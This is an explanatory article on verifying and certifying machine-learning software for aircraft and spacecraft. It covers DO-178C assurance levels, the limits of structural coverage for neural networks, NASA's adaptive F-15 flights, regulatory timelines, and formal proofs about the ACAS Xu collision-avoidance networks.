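# Verification and validation of AI for aviation and space: why methods have trailed the algorithms, and what would close the gap

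## How flight software is verified and why machine learning does not fit

Verification and validation of artificial intelligence (AI) for aviation and space means showing that machine-learning software is safe to fly. Engineers make this software by collecting examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit those examples, rather than by writing the rules themselves. Aircraft makers are interested in machine learning because rules are hard to write by hand for some useful tasks, such as finding a runway in a camera image or turning radio speech into text.

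Regulators approve flight software through procedures developed for conventional programs, which people specify in writing and then code line by line. These procedures work poorly for machine learning, and engineers disagree about how to fix this. Some favor mathematical proof, others strict control of the training data. Still others would monitor the model in flight, keep it away from critical functions, or, as space missions tend to do, check each output before anything acts on it.

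### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Suppose a manufacturer builds a landing aid in which a computer finds the runway in each image from a camera in the aircraft's nose and sends the runway's position to the autopilot. The engineers write a requirement that the aid must find the runway from three miles away, by day and in clear air. *Verification* is showing that a system meets its stated requirements, which here means running the aid on many approaches and checking that it finds the runway from three miles. *Validation* is showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the intended use. If the airline that buys the aircraft lands mostly at dusk and in haze, the aid can pass every verification test and still fail validation, because the requirement does not cover those conditions.

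*Assurance* covers the planned activities and evidence (reviews, analyses, test records) that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. *Certification* is a regulator's formal confirmation that a product meets the airworthiness rules. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The regulator certifies the aircraft as a whole and approves the landing aid's software as part of that process, based on the manufacturer's assurance evidence.

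### From hazard to assurance level

The amount of evidence a regulator requires depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Engineers therefore start with a hazard assessment, in which they list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and grade the worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for airliners, lists five grades of severity and the probability allowed for each. Engineers also use the grade to assign a *design assurance level* (DAL), a letter from A to E that sets how rigorous development must be.

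| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
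| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches grades to letters this way for airliners. For a small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA says level D may be appropriate even where a fault could lead to loss of control.

These probabilities are averages per flight hour. Engineers divide the number of times they expect a failure over the operating lives of all aircraft of a type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, the chance that a given catastrophic failure happens even once in that time is about 9%. At one in 100,000 per hour, a given major failure would happen about 900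 times. The FAA also requires that no single failure be enough to cause a catastrophic failure, regardless of probability.

The level depends on the software's function and has little to do with the technology. If the landing aid steers the autopilot close to the ground, a false runway position could destroy the aircraft, so its software belongs at level A. If it only draws an outline on a display for a pilot who can see the runway, a lower level may be enough. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reports a similar range of severity for an experimental system that uses a neural network to identify which lamp is connected to which electrical output. If the system detects nothing and the cabin lights stay dark, there is no safety effect because the emergency lights are bright enough, but the same fault is hazardous if it disables the emergency lights.

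These probabilities apply to systems. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assigns software no failure probability of its own. Engineers can use service records to estimate how often a pump wears out, but software doesn't wear out, and any mistake in it has no effect until a particular input triggers it. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors, meaning mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, from failures. Engineers traditionally looked for errors by testing exhaustively, and the FAA still considers that suitable for simple systems. For complex systems, it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. It relies instead on disciplined development, with more discipline required where the consequences of an error would be worse. "Level A" therefore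 describes how people developed a program. It isn't based on running the program for billions of hours and counting the faults, which would be very hard to do.

### DO-178C from requirement to test

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C. Regulators accept it as a *means of compliance*, a way to show that a rule is met. A manufacturer may propose another method, but Luettig and colleagues point out that this is a serious commercial risk because the regulator may reject it.

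The sequence is easier to follow with a simple program, such as one that sounds a horn to warn the crew when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is still up.

Flight software development starts with three tiers of requirements. The system requirement states the intent, for example that the crew must be warned before they land with the gear up. A high-level software requirement makes this specific by stating, for instance, that the horn must sound whenever the height is below 500 feet and the gear is not down. During design, engineers decide how to structure the software and write low-level requirements, which specify details such as which sensor to use, how many readings to take per second, and what to do with a reading that makes no sense. Programmers then write the code directly from these.

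At each step the developers maintain *traceability*, documented links between each requirement and the design, code and tests that satisfy it. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that the purpose is to let engineers justify each line of code on board by pointing to a requirement it implements. A reviewer can follow the links from requirements to code to see whether the programmers forgot something, and from code to requirements to see whether they added something nobody asked for.

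The tests come from the requirements too. Testers feed in both normal and abnormal values, such as a negative reading from a height sensor or no reading at all. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they reach. This is *structural coverage*, and the amount required depends on the level. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself.

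The rule for the horn is "if the height is below 500 feet and the gear is not down, sound the horn". One test, low with the gear up, achieves statement coverage. A second test in which the horn stays silent completes decision coverage. MC/DC needs three tests: low with the gear up (horn), high with the gear up (silence), and low with the gear down (silence). The first two differ only in height, and the first and last differ only in gear position, so the tests show the effect of each condition separately. If any code has not run after all the requirements-based tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Level D is much lighter and, according to Luettig and colleagues, may require assurance of only the high-level requirements, whereas from level C upwards the objectives extend to every tier.

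Structural coverage is a check on the tests, not a measure of the program's correctness. It is a good check as long as the program's statements and branches determine its behaviour.

### Neural networks, learned and learning

A neural network is a large formula made of many small, identical pieces. Each piece, or unit, takes some input numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with an offset $b$, and in a common design replaces any negative total with zero:

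$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The units stand in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the landing aid, the brightness of each pixel goes in at one end and the position of the runway comes out at the other. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and training sets them. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers run batches of example images through the network and compute a loss $L$, a number that measures how far the answers are from the right ones. The training program then calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss and shifts each weight a small step (of size $\eta$) in the direction that reduces it:

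$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Training goes through the whole set of images many times. During training, engineers check the results on a separate set of images to see whether the network is memorising its examples without getting better at new ones. At the end, they measure its performance on a test set that was not used in training.

The FAA distinguishes firmly between *learned* systems, whose parameters are fixed once they enter service, and *learning* systems, whose parameters keep changing in flight. Learned systems are already hard to assure, but engineers can examine them before they fly. If engineers retrain one on new data, they must put the new version through assurance again. Learning systems are harder because there is no final version to examine, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats that as a subject for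 research.

### What breaks

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, another engineering standards body, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually called AIR6988. The announcement of the European edition, EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), started from the premise that existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI, and the committee's job was to understand why. The committee later summarized its concerns in a presentation on its draft standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which was still under development according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Machine learning upsets the established standards' assumptions that people who understand a task write requirements or models for it, that people design the software so that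 others can read and audit it, and that the source code traces to functional requirements.

A machine-learning system's behaviour comes from data. Vidot and colleagues use the runway as their example. Nobody can describe, in text or even in a formal model, every way a runway may look in different weather and light and through imperfect sensors. Developers therefore collect images, perhaps millions of them, and assume the images will fill in what the written requirements leave out. To validate the system, engineers must describe the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work, and show that the images represent those conditions properly. They also need some statement of what they want that is independent of the images, because if the dataset is itself the specification, there is nothing to check it against.

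The low-level design of a neural network comes out of training. According to the FAA, programmers can still trace their code to the definition of the network, for example by showing that one line multiplies an input by a weight and another adds the offset. But they cannot trace that definition, with its thousands of weights, to a functional need such as "find the runway from three miles". Luettig and colleagues suggest treating the training data as the lowest tier of requirements, so that high-level requirements link to data requirements and then to actual datasets. This restores some of the documentation, but they acknowledge that a gap remains between the requirements and what the model does.

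People also cannot read the model. A reviewer can find the comparison with 500 feet in the horn program and know what it is for, but a trained network is a table of numbers, none of which means anything alone. This hampers safety analysis as well as code review, because safety engineers try to list the ways a part can misbehave and trace each one to its effect on the aircraft. The FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned system may not be identifiable at all. Vidot and colleagues add that training can introduce unintended behaviour, which the usual development activities neither measure nor prevent.

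Machine learning also blurs the distinction between errors and failures that allowed DO-178C to do without failure probabilities. Luettig and colleagues imagine a requirement that a model recognise an object with 98% probability. The system may meet this requirement in tests and still give wrong answers one time in fifty, so somebody has to show that those wrong answers do no harm, including on images outside the test set. A model can also get worse without any mistake by its developers, if conditions change and no longer match its training data. This looks more like the random failure of a component than a programming error, but engineers have no accepted way of calculating a rate for it.

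The airworthiness rules may not need to change. They require that equipment perform its intended function and that its failures stay within acceptable limits, whatever technology it uses. The FAA expects its rules to be adequate for learned systems, and Vidot and colleagues, who examined the European rules, also anticipate no change. But there is no accepted way to show that a learned system complies.

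### Full coverage of a runway detector

The mismatch is plainest in structural coverage. Stripped to its core, the code that runs a trained network looks something like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        total = offset of the unit
        for each input to the unit:
            total = total + weight * input
        if total < 0:
            output = 0
        else:
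            output = total
```

One image is enough to run every line. It will almost certainly take both branches of the "if", since among thousands of units some totals are negative and others positive. Each decision contains a single condition, so even MC/DC, the level A measure, requires nothing more. A real implementation is longer and includes checks on its inputs, but a few tests will generally cover it, and an image unrelated to the task would serve just as well for coverage.

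If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the same few tests would still cover 100% of the code, but the landing aid would no longer find runways. The horn's decision about when to sound is a branch in the code, so a tester who covers the branch has to test the decision. The network uses its weights to tell a runway from a motorway, and no coverage tool counts those. Researchers have tried counting the network's units instead of lines of code, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not give the same coverage of behaviour, and that there is no agreed measure of how much testing is enough.

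Avionics has relied on databases and configuration files for decades, as Vidot and colleagues note, but a network's weights can't be checked one by one as entries in a navigation database can. If the database gives a runway's length as 3,000 metres, a surveyor can measure the runway, whereas there is nothing to measure a single weight against. Full coverage still has some value because it helps find bugs in the code that runs the network, which could ruin a good model, but it provides almost no evidence that the network recognises runways correctly.

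### Spacecraft

Spacecraft developers also work from requirements to tests, but the mission owner usually decides whether to accept the software, without needing an outside certifier's approval. NASA, for instance, sets its own software requirements and decides whether a probe is ready to fly. The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries in the United States to protect the public, but that licensing is separate from approving the code that runs a probe. The owner of a robotic mission mostly risks its own money and science, and can try a new technique on one flight. An airliner's certificate covers every aircraft of the type, and the passengers have no part in the decision.

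## How far verification has trailed, and how much of the delay is institutional

Engineers have some of the same freedom with research aircraft as with robotic space missions. In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept changing their weights in flight. The FAA calls this a learning system, and in 2024 it still had no accepted way to assure one. The delay for learned systems has been shorter, but they are in a similar position.

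Committees and regulators are slow with most new technology, so some of this delay is institutional. The rest comes from not knowing how to verify and validate AI. More staff and faster ballots would shorten only the institutional delay.

### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA designed the Intelligent Flight Control System to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Pilots have occasionally landed badly damaged aircraft, usually with a lot of skill and luck. The project aimed to reduce the need for that skill and luck, according to Bomben, Smolka and colleagues in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

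When the pilot moved the stick, the controller worked out how a well-behaved aircraft would respond. It then used simplified equations of motion to calculate which positions of the control surfaces should produce that response. The real aircraft never responded exactly as calculated, so an ordinary feedback loop corrected small errors. Damage could make the errors too large for that loop. Three neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, therefore added a further correction $U$. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the rule by which the weights $W$ changed:

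$$U = W^{T}B, \qquad \dot{W} = -G\,\big(ZB + L\,|Z|\,W\big)$$

$B$ combines sensor readings and control commands into a list of numbers, and $Z$ measures the error that remains. The weights keep changing as long as there is an error, and $G$ determines how fast. The term with $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't grow too large.

The team simulated two kinds of damage in flight. In one, they froze a stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, up to four degrees from its normal position. In the other, they altered the response of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that the aircraft needed to stay stable in pitch. Pilots rated the handling as they flew in formation and tracked another aircraft at 3g, with and without the networks adapting. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the system could adjust to a failure without advance information about it, though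 they did not look for the limits of what it could handle.

NASA considered verification early on. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) addressed the subject four years before these flights. In a fact sheet that describes the tests as upcoming, NASA (2021) expected them to prove both the performance of such networks and the process for testing them.

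The engineers had two solid results. One was a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded, which rules out runaway growth in the equations but does not by itself show that the bound is small enough for the tail to survive. The other was evidence that the flight code matched the design. The designers supplied inputs with the expected outputs, and engineers ran these tests on the design model, then on the C code that a tool generated from the model, and finally on the flight computer with a simulated aircraft attached. The last run never matched exactly, because the design used 64-bit numbers and the aircraft's data bus carried 16-bit ones, so the engineers accepted small differences.

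The team could not predict from either result what the networks would do in a particular emergency. When they tested the original controller with damage on one side only, they found that a command in one axis disturbed the others and that the networks did not correct this. They had to replace the yaw part of the controller with a conventional design before the handling was acceptable.

Safety in these flights came mostly from restricting what the networks could do. Bomben and colleagues describe a "floating limiter" that let the networks' command move freely inside a small window. The window could drift slowly, far enough to re-trim a damaged aircraft. If the command stayed at the edge of the window, or crossed a fixed outer limit, the research system disengaged. The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so the limiter also had to protect against a hardware fault. The aircraft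 returned to its conventional controls whenever it left a set range of speeds, heights, attitudes and accelerations.

The tail and wings needed separate protection because the networks could combine control surfaces in unusual ways and overload the structure. The team had a model that predicted 45 loads around the aircraft and wanted to run it on board as a monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Instead, they flew only manoeuvres with a predicted worst load within 70% of the design limit, and watched the model's output from the control room. They later thought the model was too inaccurate to have worked as an on-board monitor anyway.

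In flight, the team tested a small subset of the roughly 450 configurations that the system's cockpit menus allowed. They had also planned supersonic flights, but dropped them because of design difficulties and limited resources.

All this was enough for a test pilot in a restricted range of conditions, but it gave manufacturers no general method to take to a regulator. In *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, Burken and Larson (2009) still asked, "How do you V&V [verify and validate] a Piloted Adaptive system?" In 2024 the FAA gave learning systems a low priority and expected research on assuring them to stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. If that forecast holds, an accepted method will come more than 21 years after the F-15 flights.

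### The record for learned systems

The delay for learned systems can reasonably be dated from 2012, when a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That result showed that trained networks could handle the kind of image recognition needed to find a runway. Aviation began to respond seven years later. The dates below come mainly from the joint committee's slides and from two briefings by Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on AI, *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* and *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024).

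| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | EUROCAE and SAE International set up their joint committee |
| February 2020 | EASA publishes its first AI roadmap |
| April 2021 | The committee publishes its gap analysis |
| December 2021 | EASA publishes its first technical guidance |
| August 2024 | The FAA releases its roadmap |
| November 2025 | EASA proposes its first AI rules |
| October 2026 | The committee's main standard is still a draft |

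According to the FAA's roadmap, industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". The committee's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is the most likely to supply one. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) also describes the standard as a draft. The first issue will cover only learned systems up to level C.

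The rules are further off. Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The FAA planned to publish papers on specific uses of machine learning in early 2026 but set no date for the formal guidance that would follow. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to streamline approvals of advanced aircraft, with regular reviews by their leaders. The agreement may speed up coordination, but it does not replace a technical method for verification.

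Even without a general standard, regulators can approve a product by agreeing on special criteria with its manufacturer. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager thought the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026. A first approval could therefore come before there are general methods that any manufacturer can use.

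### Committees, staff, money and data

Much of this slowness has nothing to do with neural networks. The FAA's roadmap is a good example, because the agency could write a plan without first solving the technical problem. Its outside advisers asked for one in 2022. The agency hired Pham that June, started planning in January 2023 and started writing in May. Three internal reviews and two rounds of discussion with industry followed. The roadmap came out in August 2024, although an early schedule had called for finishing it by October 2023.

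The advisers repeated their request while they waited. They warned that industry was "reluctant to introduce AI/ML technologies into new products" because nobody knew how to certify them, and they found other regulators' roadmaps too vague to help. Pham ended his 2023 briefing by listing latecomers that had done better than the pioneers, such as the iPhone after the BlackBerry, and argued that an agency that goes second can learn from the first. The argument has some merit, since Pham later credited EASA's work with helping to shape the FAA's roadmap, but it offers less to manufacturers that need an answer now.

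Standards committees are slow because they work by consensus and their members have other jobs. The joint committee planned to publish its gap analysis within six months, but it took 18 months according to the date on EUROCAE's website, or 22 according to the date on the committee's slides. The first SAE ballot on the main standard closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee had to address all of them before a second ballot planned for March 2026. EUROCAE has 12 staff for 48 active working groups and almost 150 standards in development, and relies on about 5,000 outside experts who contribute their time.

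Regulators are also short of specialists. The FAA acknowledges that its conventional aviation experience is not enough for AI. By 2024 it had hired Pham and "several" certification specialists who knew AI, and it was sending other engineers on external courses. It did not plan to train its workforce in AI safety assurance until the third quarter of 2025. A manufacturer with a novel system may therefore have few people at the agency to discuss it with.

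It is harder to tell how much research money goes to assurance. The FAA describes research on AI techniques as well established in industry and academia, but research on assuring them in safety-critical aviation as "limited", with "some" done by the FAA itself, NASA and the Department of Defense. It doesn't give assurance's share of money or papers, so this is a well-placed agency's judgement, not a measurement. The judgement is believable because a company has less reason to fund a better way of checking detectors, which would also help its competitors, than a better detector it can sell.

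Ownership of data has a similar effect. A company has little reason to give rivals the images, failure records and certification evidence it paid for. The FAA tries to get around this by holding open technical meetings where companies can share what they have learned, and by turning the results of several private projects into general policy. It also expects to need industry's full cooperation to learn enough about run-time assurance systems, in which a monitor can hand control to a trusted backup.

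These problems reinforce each other. Companies hold back products because there is no guidance, and the FAA says the pace of its guidance will depend on experience with real products and on the consensus standards. The FAA hopes to get past this with low-risk projects, where it can agree on the criteria case by case. On this view, people could have worked out acceptable methods for many uses years ago if anyone had been able to go first. I expect this is true of simple advisory tools, where a wrong answer makes a little extra work for the crew.

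### The supplements of 2011

Aviation has absorbed awkward software techniques before. When RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, it added supplements on three of them:

- object-oriented programming, which organises a program into reusable units of data and code;
- model-based development, in which engineers draw diagrams and tools often generate the code from them;
- formal methods, which use mathematical proof to do some of the work of testing.

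The supplements came roughly 20 to 25 years after the three techniques they cover were available. C++, an object-oriented language, went on sale in 1985. Airbus specified much of the A320's flight control software in diagrams during the 1980s. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, already listed formal methods as an alternative that a manufacturer could propose.

If ED-324 appears at the end of 2026, it will be published about 14 years after the ImageNet result. Aviation has taken longer over techniques that it understood quite well, so the length of the delay is not evidence of a special technical obstacle in machine learning.

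Before 2011, though, manufacturers could still certify software that used the older techniques, because the existing objectives made sense for it. Engineers could trace a requirement to a diagram or to a piece of object-oriented code, and a reviewer could read either one. The supplements mostly wrote down good practice and settled disputes about details, such as how to measure coverage when the program chooses which piece of code to call while it runs. Engineers can't trace or read a trained network in that way, and there is no established practice for level A neural networks that a committee could write down.

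The AI committee can also be compared with EUROCAE's other working groups, which share the same staff and procedures. EUROCAE launched a group on remote control towers in 2014 and published its first standard in 2016. Its group on runway weather sensors took about three years. A group on wireless links inside aircraft started in 2013 but published its equipment standard only in 2025, after working out how the links could share a radio band with the altimeters without interfering with them. At more than seven years, the AI committee is towards the slow end of this range. The subjects differ too much for a precise comparison, but these cases suggest that EUROCAE can move quite fast when the technical questions are easy.

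The F-15 programme had few of the institutional problems. NASA didn't have to satisfy an outside certifier or wait for a ballot. It had specialists in neural networks and flight testing, owned the aircraft, and could collect its own data. NASA still could not verify what the networks would learn, and had to rely on limiters and a conventional controller. This is good evidence of a technical obstacle, although systems that keep learning in operation are harder to assure than those fixed after training, and the team was short of money for some of the work.

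The committee's draft also points to a technical cause of the delay. SAE International and EUROCAE say the ceiling at level C guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. More staff might have helped the committee publish sooner but would not have removed those uncertainties. The FAA says the largest challenge is assuring *innocuity*, which means showing that whatever a system does beyond its intended function causes no unacceptable harm. In 2024 the agency was still planning research to collect the kinds of unexpected behaviour that learned systems show.

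Normal slowness can therefore explain most of the wait for a standard at level C and below. A better-staffed process that started sooner might have produced one several years ago. Normal slowness explains much less of why there is still no method for levels A and B, which the draft doesn't cover. In 2024 the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years, but only "with focused and deliberate research". If such research has been scarce because it pays badly, some of the technical delay also has an institutional cause, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate technical causes from institutional ones.

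## The case for mathematical proof

Researchers in formal methods think levels A and B still need proof that a network behaves acceptably over whole regions of inputs at once. Testers can run a network on only a finite number of inputs, which cannot cover everything it will meet in service. Aviation already accepts such proofs for ordinary code under the 2011 supplement on formal methods.

Sampling works much better for the landing-gear horn than for a network. One test at 300 feet with the gear up also covers 299 and 301 feet, because the same branch of the code handles all of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that a slight change to a network's input can produce a wrong output, so a correct answer at one point guarantees little about nearby points. Testing more points soon becomes impractical. Testing a network with five inputs at 1,000 values of each requires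 a million billion runs. At a million runs per second, that would take about 32 years and still leave the inputs between those points untested.

### What a proof has to show

Engineers choose a region of inputs $X$ and a set of safe outputs $Y$. They then ask whether a trained network $f$ satisfies

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For the landing aid, $X$ might contain every version of one photograph in which each pixel is within one brightness step of the original. $Y$ might contain every runway position within ten metres of the true one. A program called a solver searches for an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If it finds one, engineers can feed this *counterexample* to the network and see the fault. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all of $X$, including inputs nobody thought to test.

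A solver is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property holds, but the time needed can be impractically long.

The units described earlier, which replace a negative total with zero, are called rectified linear units (ReLUs). *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that everything else in such a network is linear, and standard linear-programming software handles linear problems easily. If we knew which units were "on" (passing their total through) and which were "off" (giving zero), the network would reduce to a single linear formula. But which units are on changes from one part of $X$ to another. A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, which for 300 units is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, although many patterns contradict themselves and never occur.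 Each pattern is like a path through the horn program, but there are too many patterns to test them all.

In the worst case there is no known way around this. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving a large family of notoriously hard puzzles. One of these, 3-SAT, asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every condition on a list hold. A typical condition is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can check it:

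$$\max(0,\; c - a - b)$$

This gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network that sums one such unit per condition therefore outputs 0 exactly when the puzzle is solved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks of this kind, which also have two units per variable to rule out in-between values such as 0.5. A solver that was fast on every network would be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

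### Bounds and splits

Many practical questions are much easier than the worst case. Modern solvers take advantage of this by bounding the output and splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

Suppose two height sensors each send a reading between 0 and 1, and a network with two units calculates how much they disagree:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

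The output is simply the difference between the readings, so it can't exceed 1. The engineers want a proof that it never exceeds 1.2.

*Interval bounds* require the least computation. The solver pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of $h_2$, so the solver bounds $y$ between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove the property, even though the property is true. The bound of 2 combines the largest $h_1$, which occurs when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

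The solver can instead split the problem according to whether the unit $h_1$ is on or off:

- If it is on, $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The total in $h_2$ is then zero or negative, so $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1.
- If it is off, $h_1 = 0$ and $y = h_2$, which is at most 1.

The two cases cover every possible input, so the property is proved. The solver needed only two of the four possible cases because, in each, the state of one unit determined the state of the other.

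This method is called *branch and bound*. The solver calculates bounds, drops every case in which they prove the property, splits the remaining cases and repeats. A solver can also split the input ranges. If it halves each sensor's range, interval bounds alone give $y \le 1$ in all four boxes. Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs, but halving the range of each of 20 inputs would produce about a million boxes.

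Tighter bounds can make splits unnecessary. When $t$ lies between $-1$ and 1, $\max(0, t)$ never rises above the straight line $(t+1)/2$. Putting this line in place of both units gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \;=\; 1$$

The readings cancel out, and the solver proves the property without splitting. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, calculates straight-line bounds like these on a graphics processor. It adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits when they still aren't tight enough.

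Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It treats the weighted sums in the network as equations and temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its weighted sum. It then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit only after five repairs to that unit. The team found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine all the others.

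### Proofs about ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that gives advice on turning. It is a version of ACAS X, a newer design than the TCAS system carried by airliners, intended to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts. Its designers modelled encounters as a series of decisions under uncertainty, calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a large lookup table.

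The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The option with the lowest score is chosen.

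These networks were unusually good candidates for proof. They were small, and people could say what the networks should do, partly because the table already gave an answer for each situation. They were still far larger than the networks earlier specialised tools had handled, which had a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total solving time |
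|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
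| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the next is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Advice is consistent within a given region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved | 5.5 to 50 hours |

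The 35 refutations were harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and the team decided this was acceptable even when it gave "clear of conflict" the worst score. The requirement was wrong, which is a validation problem. The refutation for "weak left" exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and needed retraining.

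### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. In flight, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and a second later the system gives new advice. A proof that the system avoids collisions has to cover this whole sequence, which engineers call the closed loop.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof for the 45 networks. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A safe system should at least pass under these generous assumptions.

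Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. They took every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and divided these situations into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
2. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. The program rounds those earlier positions to a grid and runs the networks on them. It keeps only the positions from which the networks' advice leads to the collision.
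4. The program repeats this until no earlier positions remain, which proves that the group can't be reached, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. The system's range ends there, so an encounter could begin at that point and end in a collision.

The program usually found a route to a collision in less than a minute. The routes might have been artefacts of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the way of a faster aircraft chasing it, but the advice turned it back into the aircraft's path. In another, the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. The advice switched from weak left to strong right just before the collision, probably because of the jump.

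Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for a narrower range of drone speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes on a large server. They found a collision at 964 feet per second, so the safe range could not extend much lower. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the result is of little use to most drones, but it shows how a proof could set the limits of an operational design domain.

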